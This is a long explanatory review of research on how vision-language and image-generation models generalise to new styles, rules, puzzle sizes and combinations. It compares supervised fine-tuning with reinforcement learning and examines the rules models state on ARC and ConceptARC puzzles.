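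The result was less clear when the starting dataset was CC12M, which contains about 12 million web images. When the other styles were present, adding the 330 classes raised accuracy from 51.2% to 51.7% on sketches and from 46.1% to 48.7% on clipart. Kempf and colleagues point out that CC12M already contains many sketches and clipart images, so the tested style was never entirely new. Even so, adding sketches of the 330 classes to CC12M without the other styles lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%.

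The model failed most clearly on doodles. It recognised 50.7% of doodles from the classes it had seen in that style but only 1.7% from the 15 others. Removing words such as "doodle" from the captions didn't help. Kempf and colleagues then compared which neurons in the image network mattered most for each class in each style, and found that doodles shared fewer of these neurons with the other styles. This suggests that the network processes doodles separately, so what it has learned about penguins from photographs does little to help it recognise a doodle of one. The evidence is limited because the model failed so completely on only this one style.

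Kempf and colleagues also suggest that compositional generalisation may explain why removing near-duplicates lowered CLIP's performance so little. CLIP could still have learned the style from the remaining drawings and the objects from the photographs.

### Generative models in 2026

Recent comparisons suggest that newer generative models also do worse on unusual combinations. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested eight VLMs on images that break the usual patterns of what occurs together. The open models' accuracy was 37% to 45% lower on these images than on ordinary ones. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) asked image generators to draw 113 rare pairs of concepts and a common counterpart for each. The generators consistently scored lower on the rare pairs.

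A rare pair may also be harder to draw, or harder for an automatic grader to recognise. The grader in the second comparison was a VLM. Sethi and colleagues argue more generally that scores on pretrained generators cannot distinguish generalisation from the retrieval of familiar patterns.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, show that a correlation with frequency can be misleading. They found that Stable Diffusion 3 was better at drawing a given number of objects when that number was common in LAION-2B's captions. To test whether it fails on large numbers because it has seen too few examples, they trained small diffusion models from scratch on rendered scenes, in which the numbers from one to ten were either equally common or as unevenly distributed as on the web.

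With 10,000 or 50,000 images, the models were bad at counting even when all the numbers were equally common, and the uneven distribution made them worse. With 100,000 images they did much better, largely regardless of the distribution. Fixing the objects' positions in the picture helped at every dataset size. Large numbers of objects are rare on the web, but they also make pictures more complicated, and in these experiments the complexity mattered more than the rarity. The correlation between frequency and accuracy in CLIP could have a similar hidden cause if common objects are also easier to recognise.

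Jeong and colleagues then built ten-by-ten grids of combinations, such as sphere colour by cube colour, and held some out of training. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as they held out more of the grid, and larger training sets only partly made up for this. The models did best with colours and worst with spatial relations. The same decline appeared with pairs of more realistic objects, such as laptops, that never occurred together in training. When prompted for such a pair, the models often drew only one object.

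## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on synthetic visual tasks

Jeong and colleagues trained small diffusion models from scratch, but training a large VLM that way would be very expensive. Researchers more often train a pretrained VLM further on synthetic tasks, then test it on a changed version of those tasks. Its performance on the changed tasks depends partly on the training method.

### Imitating answers and earning rewards

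Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers. Each example pairs a question x with an answer y, which often includes worked steps, and training raises the probability of every word in y given the words before it. For an answer of T words, training minimises

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

Only the given answer counts, so the model gets no credit for a different correct solution.

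In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. GRPO usually also divides these values by the spread of the rewards. If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so researchers often first train it to imitate example answers.

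Rewarding the final answer can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, as it did with the question parser in the CLEVR-POC experiments.

### A card game and a walk through New York

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on one VLM, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. After an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, they continued with either more of it or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each.

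Their first task, GeneralPoints, is a card game. The model receives four playing cards, as a picture or as text, and must combine their numbers into an equation that equals 24, using each card once. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of them. The prompt gives the current values, so the model only has to follow the rule, not discover it. With an ace, a three, a six and a king, for example, the two rules need different equations:

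King as 10: 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24

King as 13: (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24

A model that has learned to treat every king as 10, whatever the prompt, will offer the first equation in both cases.

In the second task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through a city, using street photographs or descriptions of them, and chooses an action at each point. In training it specifies turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it must use relative directions, such as "slightly left".

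Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance of the tasks while keeping the original rules. They trained models on black suits and tested them on red ones. They also trained models on routes in New York and tested them on 18 other routes in nine cities. The table shows percentage accuracy on the changed tasks.

| Change in the test | Task | Starting model | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
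|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values | Cards as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words | Navigation by text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words | Navigation by photographs | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of suits | Cards as pictures | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Cities | Navigation by photographs | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In every row, imitation lowered the score and reinforcement learning raised it. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% would be expected if the model kept answering with compass directions, which the new rule doesn't allow.

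The size of the effect is harder to judge. With new card values, reinforcement learning raised the score by only about three points, and the model still failed on most hands. Some of these failures may be arithmetic errors, because the training hands never required calculations with a card worth 11, 12 or 13. The scores for new direction words count single steps rather than whole routes. With photographs, neither method got more than 1% of whole routes right under the new rule. The scores for new cities count whole routes, and correspond to 3 of 18 correct for the starting model, 2 after imitation and 14 after reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore lost only one route, but the gain from reinforcement learning is too large to be chance.

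The model trained by imitation also did poorly on the picture version of the card game under the rule it had practised. Chu and colleagues tried ten further combinations of settings, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30%. They suspect that the model concentrated on the many words of reasoning in each answer and neglected the few that name the cards. Its low score on red suits may therefore reflect a failure to learn the game as well as a failure to generalise. The model trained by reinforcement learning also had some direct help with vision, because its reward included a penalty for misreading the cards.

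The test prompts may have contained a contradiction. In the paper's example prompt for the new rule, the three face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but still 10 in the instructions on output format. If the actual test used this wording, it would have most disadvantaged a model already inclined to use 10.

Practice at correcting mistakes explains part of reinforcement learning's advantage. In the card game, the model could try up to five times, with feedback from the checking program after each attempt. The model practised this during reinforcement learning, while the main imitation examples contained only correct first answers. In the text version, Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points with one.

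The results of reinforcement learning also depended on how much imitation training came first. Without any, the model's output rambled and its performance never improved. After too much, its accuracy under the new direction rule was below 1%, and reinforcement learning could not restore it.

### Whether varied data rescues imitation

Lin, Sang and Wang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reached a different conclusion using the card game GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They found that varying the prompts during training removed a shortcut and helped models generalise well to new instructions. Such a shortcut could arise in the card game if every training prompt gives the king the value 10, because a model can then ignore that instruction without doing worse in training.

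Varied prompts did not address harder problems, so Lin and colleagues also added worked reasoning to the answers. This markedly improved results on larger Sokoban grids with more boxes, on hands of five cards, and on card values outside the training range. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

Chu and colleagues had also tried more varied imitation data in the text version of the card game, and the model still overfitted. They attributed this to the method rather than the data. But the examples they added contained wrong attempts and the checker's feedback, which did not make reading the card values any more necessary, so their result is compatible with the later one.

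Reinforcement learning used the same fixed prompts, but the model kept its ability to follow a new rule. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) describes earlier research that may explain why. GRPO appears to strengthen existing abilities with fairly small changes to the model, while imitation can overwrite earlier skills. The navigation scores fit this explanation, because the starting model already followed the new direction words 80.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning may have preserved and sharpened that ability without teaching the model anything new about following rules.

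*Rethinking* reports that imitation generalises as well as reinforcement learning, given enough examples from a suitable source. For VLMs, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still treats the advantage of reinforcement learning as real, but tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for imitation. Both papers attribute much of the difference in generalisation to the data.

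The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Chu and colleagues' title. Training a model for a long time to imitate uniform examples can destroy its ability to follow a changed rule, and more varied examples can prevent this. But varied prompts also make the test less new, because a model trained on many different instructions about card values has already met changes of rule. A fair comparison would give supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same varied prompts and keep the same kind of rule change out of training for both.

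### Learning two skills separately

A new combination of skills is a harder test than a new card value. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ComPABench, a benchmark for testing such combinations. In one task, models calculate the area of shapes with marked dimensions. In the other, they find the grid position of the shape closest to a target. The models trained on 4,000 examples of each task, then had to find the combined area of a target and its nearest neighbour, a type of question that was not in the training data.

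Every task had a text version and a picture version. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 3-billion and 7-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the combined task, after training on the two separate tasks in the same format.

| Training | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Pictures, 3B | Pictures, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Imitation | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
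| Reinforcement learning | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

On the text tasks, training by imitation again removed an ability. The original models solved almost half the combined problems. After imitation, they were nearly perfect on the separate tasks but solved almost none of the combined ones. The training answers included worked reasoning, which evidently isn't enough on its own for models trained this way to combine skills. All of that reasoning stopped after one skill, so the models may have learned to stop there too.

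Reinforcement learning raised the text scores far above those of the original models. With pictures, the larger model scored 31.2% after the same training. Alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning worked even worse, and the small model scored 2.6% and the large one 1.0%.

A skill learned from text hardly carried over to pictures. After imitation training on text, the larger model found the right grid position in 99.8% of text problems but only 4.2% of picture problems. Reinforcement learning on text raised the picture score to 5.2%. Text training was more useful as preparation for picture training. With reinforcement learning, the small model reached 64.4% on grid positions when it trained on text before pictures, compared with 49.6% when it trained on pictures alone.

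Li and colleagues also changed the goals, asking for the largest area or the farthest shape. On the largest area, models scored below 2% after imitation and about 95% after reinforcement learning. On the farthest shape, the better training method depended on model size. The small model scored 74.2% after imitation and 44.0% after reinforcement learning, while the larger model scored 27.8% and 83.8%.

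To improve the picture results, Li and colleagues had the model describe the picture in words before reasoning about it. They also rewarded correct intermediate steps, such as a shape's area or a distance. The table shows the effect on the larger model. The last column is the product of the first two scores, a rough estimate of what the model would score if it combined the skills without further loss.

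| Reinforcement learning with | Area | Position | Combined task | Area × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 74.6 | 83.2 | 31.2 | 62 |
| Description first | 87.4 | 84.6 | 28.0 | 74 |
| Rewards for steps | 76.0 | 85.8 | 39.6 | 65 |
| Both | 73.8 | 88.4 | 52.8 | 65 |

Describing the picture first made the model better at areas but slightly worse at the combined task, so better reading of the picture was not enough. Rewarding steps helped somewhat, and adding descriptions to those rewards helped much more. The gap between the last two columns shrank from 31 points to 12. A description may give the shapes' sizes and positions in a form that both skills can use, and the rewards for steps may train the model to make the description accurate. The combined pictures were also more crowded than the separate ones, so some of the remaining gap may come from crowding rather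 than from difficulty combining skills.

### Jigsaws with more pieces

Larger problems require applying the same rules more times. *JigShape* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tests VLMs on jigsaws of up to 256 pieces. Each side of a piece is flat or has a tab or a blank (a hole that fits a tab). Flat sides appear only on the puzzle's border, and the pieces are never rotated. The model receives a picture of all the pieces, shuffled and numbered, and must give the row and column of each one.

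The table shows the percentage of pieces in the right place. The second row is a calculation, added here for comparison.

| Method | 4×4 | 8×8 | 12×12 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Using only the flat sides | 56.3 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5, no fine-tuning | 69.7 | 4.4 | 0.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 97.3 | 27.3 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, fine-tuned | 97.8 | 33.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

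Li and colleagues fine-tuned both models on puzzles of all four sizes, so only the pictures in the test were new, not the sizes. The training set contained 3,000 puzzles of the smallest size, 2,000 of the next, 1,000 with 12×12 pieces and 500 of the largest. The models therefore failed on 12×12 puzzles even though they had been trained on puzzles of that size.

The corner pieces are evidence that Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 had learned some of the rules of jigsaws, rather than relying entirely on something that works only for small puzzles. A piece with flat sides at the top and left can only go in the top left corner, so placing it requires no search or comparison with other pieces. Both models placed over 99% of corners correctly in 4×4 puzzles, but in 12×12 puzzles Qwen3-VL placed 34.2% correctly and Gemma3 39.7%. They had learned what a corner looks like and where it goes, but often failed to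 apply that knowledge in a crowded picture.

The calculated row in the table supports the same conclusion. Suppose a player places the four corner pieces correctly, arranges the other border pieces at random along their correct sides, and arranges the rest at random in the middle. On average, one piece on each side and one in the middle will be correct by chance. That makes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 correct pieces in a puzzle of any size, or 6.3% of the 144 pieces in a 12×12 puzzle. Both fine-tuned models did worse than this on 12×12 puzzles.

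The difficulty could lie in seeing the pieces or in keeping track of 144 positions while writing the answer. Each piece is about 200 pixels a side in the large puzzles, slightly more than in the small ones, so the picture loses no detail unless the model shrinks large pictures. Another experiment gave the models the positions of 60 of the 64 pieces in an 8×8 puzzle. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL placed 25% of the other four correctly, the same as guessing among the four empty places. The length of the answer can hardly explain this failure, since only four pieces were left to place. However, the model had not been trained with such hints, and it had to find those four pieces among 64.

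Li and colleagues also replaced the interlocking pieces of the 4×4 puzzles with plain rectangles. Qwen3-VL fell from 97.3% to 10.0%, Gemma3 from 97.8% to 13.8% and GPT-5.5 from 69.7% to 23.9%. They conclude that the fine-tuned models relied on the shape of the edges and made little use of the picture on the pieces. However, a straight side in training always meant the border of the puzzle, and no training piece had four straight sides. The rectangles therefore removed the interlocking edges and also made straight sides a misleading cue.

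Shape alone also cannot account for the success on ordinary 4×4 puzzles. On each side of the border, the two pieces between the corners have the same shape with a probability of 1/8. Only their pictures can then tell them apart, and a player who ignores the pictures will guess wrong half the time. Such a player could completely solve at most

(1 − 1/16)⁴ ≈ 77%

of the puzzles. Qwen3-VL solved 90.8% and Gemma3 89.2%, so both must have used the pictures to some extent.

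Too little training on large puzzles is another possible cause. Li and colleagues gave larger puzzles more weight in training, and accuracy fell at every size. They see this as a sign that current designs cannot learn the task. But accuracy on 4×4 puzzles fell from 97.3% to 56.4%, so the new weighting may just have been a bad way to train. To test whether the models had learned a rule that extends to new sizes, one could leave 12×12 puzzles out of training and show each piece in a separate, enlarged picture.

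### Practice on twenty kinds of puzzle

Success on one synthetic task matters more if it carries over to others. Alam, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *SPHINX*, built a generator for 25 types of visual puzzle, including symmetry, counting and shortest paths. They trained four VLMs by reinforcement learning on 20 types and held out the other five entirely, which is a stricter test than using new pictures of familiar puzzles. The scores are percentages.

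| Model | Trained types, before | Trained types, after | Held-out types, before | Held-out types, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.6 | 32.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.5 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 30.6 | 44.0 | 24.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.3 | 44.6 | 26.4 | 30.4 |

All four models improved on the held-out puzzle types, but three of them improved less than half as much as they did on the trained types. People averaged 75.8% on the full set of puzzles, so even the trained types remained difficult for these small models.

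The held-out puzzle types differed in how much they resembled the trained ones. All four models improved by 6 to 16 points at counting small shapes inside, outside, above or below larger ones. Alam and colleagues point out that this puzzle resembles a trained one about counting objects on a stack of sheets. At counting the tiles that differ between two coloured boards, the changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2. Each type had only 100 questions, so small changes for a single model are weak evidence of a real effect.

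Some of the improvement may come from better question-answering habits rather than from learning visual rules. The reward included a small bonus for the right format, and many puzzles are multiple-choice. A control model rewarded only for format would show how much this matters. But the improvement extended beyond the puzzles. On eight outside benchmarks, scores rose in 26 of 32 comparisons, with average gains per model of 0.6 to 2.8 points.

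### Practice on rules and their combinations

*RuleForge* held out less from training than SPHINX did. Each problem in its dataset, Bongard-Forge100k, shows six pictures that follow a rule and six that don't. One test uses new pictures of familiar rules, and the other uses 24 new combinations of familiar rules. Neither test includes a new basic rule, just as a new environment in CLEVR-POC can consist of familiar constraints.

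Xu and colleagues trained four small models in three stages. The first trained them by imitation to recognise and describe rules. The second also trained them to imitate programs that draw scenes. In the third, the models wrote their own programs and were rewarded when the resulting scenes obeyed the rule. The table shows the percentage of correct scenes when the models were given the rule in words.

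| Model | Familiar rules, imitation | Familiar rules, with rewards | New combinations, imitation | New combinations, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP | 60.4 | 71.0 | 23.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.6 | 61.2 | 25.0 | 34.5 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 59.6 | 67.5 | 18.8 | 25.2 |
| Show-o2 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 10.4 | 23.0 |

Training with rewards improved all four models, and three of them gained more on new combinations than on familiar rules. These gains are consistent with Chu and colleagues' conclusion, but the third stage also changed the data. Its prompts covered 163 combinations of rules, excluding the held-out ones, whereas the programs used for imitation covered the 62 basic rules. The models may have improved because they practised more combinations, as in the experiments with grids of colours and shapes. Xu and colleagues also trained each model only once.

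Imitating the same examples in the first stage had mixed effects on the models' ability to choose the right rule for a set of pictures. UniLIP's accuracy on new combinations rose from 37.6% to 69.5%. Qwen3-VL's fell from 62.5% to 57.6%, even though its accuracy on familiar rules doubled from 42.3% to 84.9%.

In another test, UniLIP had to work out the rule from the pictures, state it in words, and then draw scenes from its own statement. On a sample of new combinations, 21.2% of its scenes were correct, compared with 50.1% when it was given the correct rule. Finding the rule was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Experiments on ConceptARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, examine more closely the rules that models state.

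### Rewards for drawing simple shapes

Programs that check outputs can also provide rewards for training image generators. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had generators draw coloured circles, squares and triangles from instructions such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". A program finds the shapes in the picture and checks every constraint. It works directly on the pixels, so the generator cannot exploit the errors of a neural network judge.

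Li and colleagues trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on easy instructions, which had limited complexity and used constraints from at most one family, such as counts or positions. They trained another copy on instructions as varied and complex as those in the test. The test's larger scenes and mixtures of constraint families were new to the first copy, while only the individual instructions were new to the second. The test was not designed to try either copy on entirely new types of constraint. The table shows the percentage of pictures that met every constraint.

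| Training | All test instructions | Slightly above easy range | Further above | Most complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Easy instructions | 28.3 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Instructions like the test | 46.6 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 21.8 |

Training on easy instructions helped with harder ones, but less as complexity grew. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to satisfy single constraints reliably from easy tasks, but must practise on large scenes to satisfy many at once. On scenes above the easy range, the first copy closed 79% of the gap to the second in partial scores for counts, but only 55% in how often it got every count in a scene right. For spatial relations, the figures were 64% and 46%.

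Part of this difference may arise because the success rates for individual constraints multiply, as they did for the generated circles and triangles in Okawa and colleagues' experiments. A model that independently satisfies each of ten constraints 90% of the time satisfies all ten in only 35% of pictures.

The training also carried over to ordinary prompts about everyday objects. On GenEval, a benchmark of such prompts, the model's score rose from 0.616 to 0.729 after training on easy scenes of shapes. A copy trained instead on prompts naming real objects, taken from the GenEval2 benchmark, reached only 0.688. The shape-trained model led mainly on positions (by 0.150) and counts (by 0.103). It led by only 0.025 on giving each object its own colour, the binding problem that CLIP struggles with. On 160 prompts from outside the synthetic set, human judges preferred the shape-trained model's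 pictures to the original model's 71.6% of the time. However, training on flat shapes worsened the style of some pictures. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading.

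## Abstract grid puzzles and the rules that models state

The programs that rewarded image generators checked only the finished picture, and most tests likewise score only the answer. With puzzles made of small coloured grids, researchers can also examine the rule behind the answer, because it is short enough for a model to write down and a person to judge.

### ARC and ConceptARC

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle, called a task, usually shows two to five pairs of grids. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer this rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid, building the answer cell by cell. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells in ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

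Chollet wanted the rules to rely only on ideas that all people share, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Every task has its own rule, so practice on one task should help little with the next. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In this form, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of 100 tasks in 2024. People averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

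An ARC task often mixes several ideas, which makes it hard to tell what a model has understood. In 2023 Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell therefore created ConceptARC, a simpler collection of puzzles covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids. Researchers usually count every test grid as a task, which gives 480 tasks.

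### Two rules that fit the same examples

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state a rule with each ConceptARC answer. In one task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the correct answer is a single cell in the colour at the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4, given the colours as digits, instead stated that the answer was the second smallest of the digits that occur least often, or the only such digit if there was just one.

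The invented rows below show how both rules can fit the same examples.

| Row | As digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: red, green, cyan | 2 3 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Example: blue, blue, yellow, blue, blue | 1 1 4 1 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Example: orange, magenta, blue | 7 6 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Test: red, grey, brown | 2 5 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Test: yellow, brown, blue | 4 9 1 | 9 | 4 |

The two rules agree on all three examples and on the first test row, and differ only on the last test row. Claude's rule depends on the numerical order of the digits, which are arbitrary labels for colours. If green had the digit 9 instead of 3, the rule would return cyan for the first row, although the picture would look the same.

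In the real task, Claude's rule happened to give the correct answer. In a task that required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to remove the two smallest objects, choosing the one with the lower digit in a tie. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

### Judging the rule as well as the answer

Beger and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) on all 480 tasks, presented both as text and as images. In some runs the models could write and run Python code. The table gives the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort, with one attempt per task. The human percentage comes from the 2023 study, whose participants saw images.

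| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

Some of the differences between models come from formatting. When the researchers also accepted grids with extra brackets or unusual separators, Claude's score on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, while o3's stayed the same.

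The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the task's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule doesn't fit them. The next table covers only correct answers, from tests where the models could use Python.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
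| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 stated an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for people. A model that matched people in accuracy was therefore less likely to have found the idea the task was meant to test.

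In a task about stacked shapes, Claude's unintended rule was to choose the colour whose cells filled the smallest share of the space around them, instead of the shape at the bottom of the stack. In another task, o3 had to decide whether a line belonged at the top or on the right, and its rule left out the feature that determined the correct answer. Because only two answers were plausible, such a rule succeeds about half the time.

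On text, 52.1% of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted every example. Together, the figures for right and wrong grids imply that o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule. When it stated an unintended rule, its grid was still correct about 55% of the time, so these rules often worked as shortcuts.

Classifying the rules requires judgement. When four people independently classified 192 of them, pairs of judges agreed 84.8% of the time on average. This much disagreement could move the percentages by several points, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 27% and 7% unless judges were systematically stricter with the machine-written rules.

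### Whether a stated rule is the one a model used

A model could state a plausible rule that it did not use to find its answer. To look for this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with its accompanying grid, even when the grid was wrong. On text, the rule and grid matched in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. The figures for images were similar.

This check eliminates rules unrelated to the answer, but it can't distinguish between two rules that produce the same grid. In the first test row above, for example, "second smallest digit" and "middle colour" both give 5. The matches on wrong grids are stronger evidence, because a rule written only to sound sensible would rarely reproduce a particular mistake.

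A model also does not have one fixed rule for each task. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 tasks. Overall accuracy and the share of each kind of rule hardly changed between runs, but the rule for a given task fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. For example, a model's rule may be to name the middle colour on one run and to sort digits on the next.

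### Gaps in the comparison with people

The 2023 human study kept no rules for wrong answers, and 18.8% of the rules for correct answers were missing or too vague to classify. If all of these had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is improbable, because people who wrote vague rules had still solved the task, and 91% of the rules that could be classified were the intended ones. But the true difference may well be smaller than the one between 27% for o3 and 7% for humans.

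LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, study the rules behind people's wrong answers without asking people to state them. They took wrong answers to ARC tasks from a study of more than 1,700 people. For each one, they gave a language model a program that solves the task correctly, and the model proposed changes to a few of its lines. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the person's wrong grid. They found such a program for 49.1% of the wrong attempts.

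The recovered programs were shorter than the correct ones, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten them, so people seem to simplify. In one case the program selected the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the recovered errors came from rules that fit some of the examples, and 1.7% came from a rule that fit all of them.

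That is far below the 52.1% for o3's wrong answers on text, which suggests that people rarely go wrong by finding a valid but unintended rule. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. LeGris and colleagues used the harder ARC tasks, and their method searches only for programs close to the correct one, so it would probably miss a rule as different from the intended one as sorting digits.

Another objection is that people saw colours while the models saw digits. Someone given rows of digits might also start sorting them. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. But they are arguing against earlier claims that high scores on the digit version demonstrate humanlike abstraction, and the models' rules are relevant to those claims whatever people would do with digits.

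When o3 saw the same kind of pictures as people, 30% of its correct answers still came with an unintended or wrong rule, so the digits can't fully explain these rules. This evidence is only partial, because o3 may have used Python to turn some pictures into digits, and misreading a picture can also produce an odd rule.

There is also direct evidence that models depend on the digits. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC tasks with a symbol such as "!" or "&" in place of each digit. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs to 63.2% and 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. But grids of punctuation may be harder to read. Reassigning the ten digits to different colours would be a cleaner control, because every character would be familiar.

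### Grids as pictures

On images, by contrast, grid accuracy understated how often models found the intended rule. With Python, o3 produced the correct grid in 29.2% of tasks but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. The corresponding figures were 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini, and 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude.

The two percentages for o3 cover partly different tasks. In about 20% of tasks it stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong, and in about 9% it got the grid right with some other rule. When it stated the intended rule, its grid was correct only 51% of the time on images, compared with 96% on text. The usual causes were visual errors, such as a wrong grid size, an object one cell out of place or a colour given the wrong number. The judges apparently overlooked these errors when checking whether rules and grids matched, since the match rate on images could not otherwise have reached 97.4%.

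But pictures also made the rule itself harder to find. When the puzzles were given as text, o3 stated the intended rule in about 57% of tasks, counting both the tasks it solved and those it got wrong.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated seeing from reasoning more deliberately. A VLM first described each image separately, so that it couldn't compare the examples while describing them. A model then looked for the rule using these descriptions. On three sets of puzzles similar to ARC, this worked much better than showing a VLM all the images together. A weak model given a strong model's descriptions came close to the strong model's own score.

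Wang and colleagues also read through the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. Better vision would probably fix fewer than that, because the researchers assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, and perception comes before reasoning. If a model misread an example and would also have missed the rule, the failure counted only as one of perception. The instructions for the descriptions also told the model to look for objects, colours and shapes, which may have pointed it towards the intended kind of rule.

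Researchers have tested newer models on other image puzzles, but these differ too much from ConceptARC for a direct comparison. *MMGR* (2025) had image and video generators draw the answers to ARC tasks. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures with the same pattern, such as small-large-small, under a made-up name. The models then had to apply the name to one of two further pictures, either one with the same pattern in new objects or one with the old objects in a different pattern. *Vis2State* (2026) lists scores on two collections of visual puzzles, PuzzleVQA and VisuLogic. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested models on game-like boards, shown as pictures or written as text.

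| Published | Test with images | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drawing the answers to ARC tasks | Nano-banana Pro | 30.4% |
| October 2026 | Choosing the same pattern in new objects | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% each |
| November 2026 | PuzzleVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% |
| November 2026 | VisuLogic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.8% |
| November 2026 | VisuLogic | GPT-5.5 | 43.5% |
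| November 2026 | VisuLogic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.6% |
| November 2026 | Game-like boards, one turn | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.2% (80.0% as text) |
| November 2026 | Game-like boards, one turn | GPT-6.1 | 61.8% (66.2% as text) |

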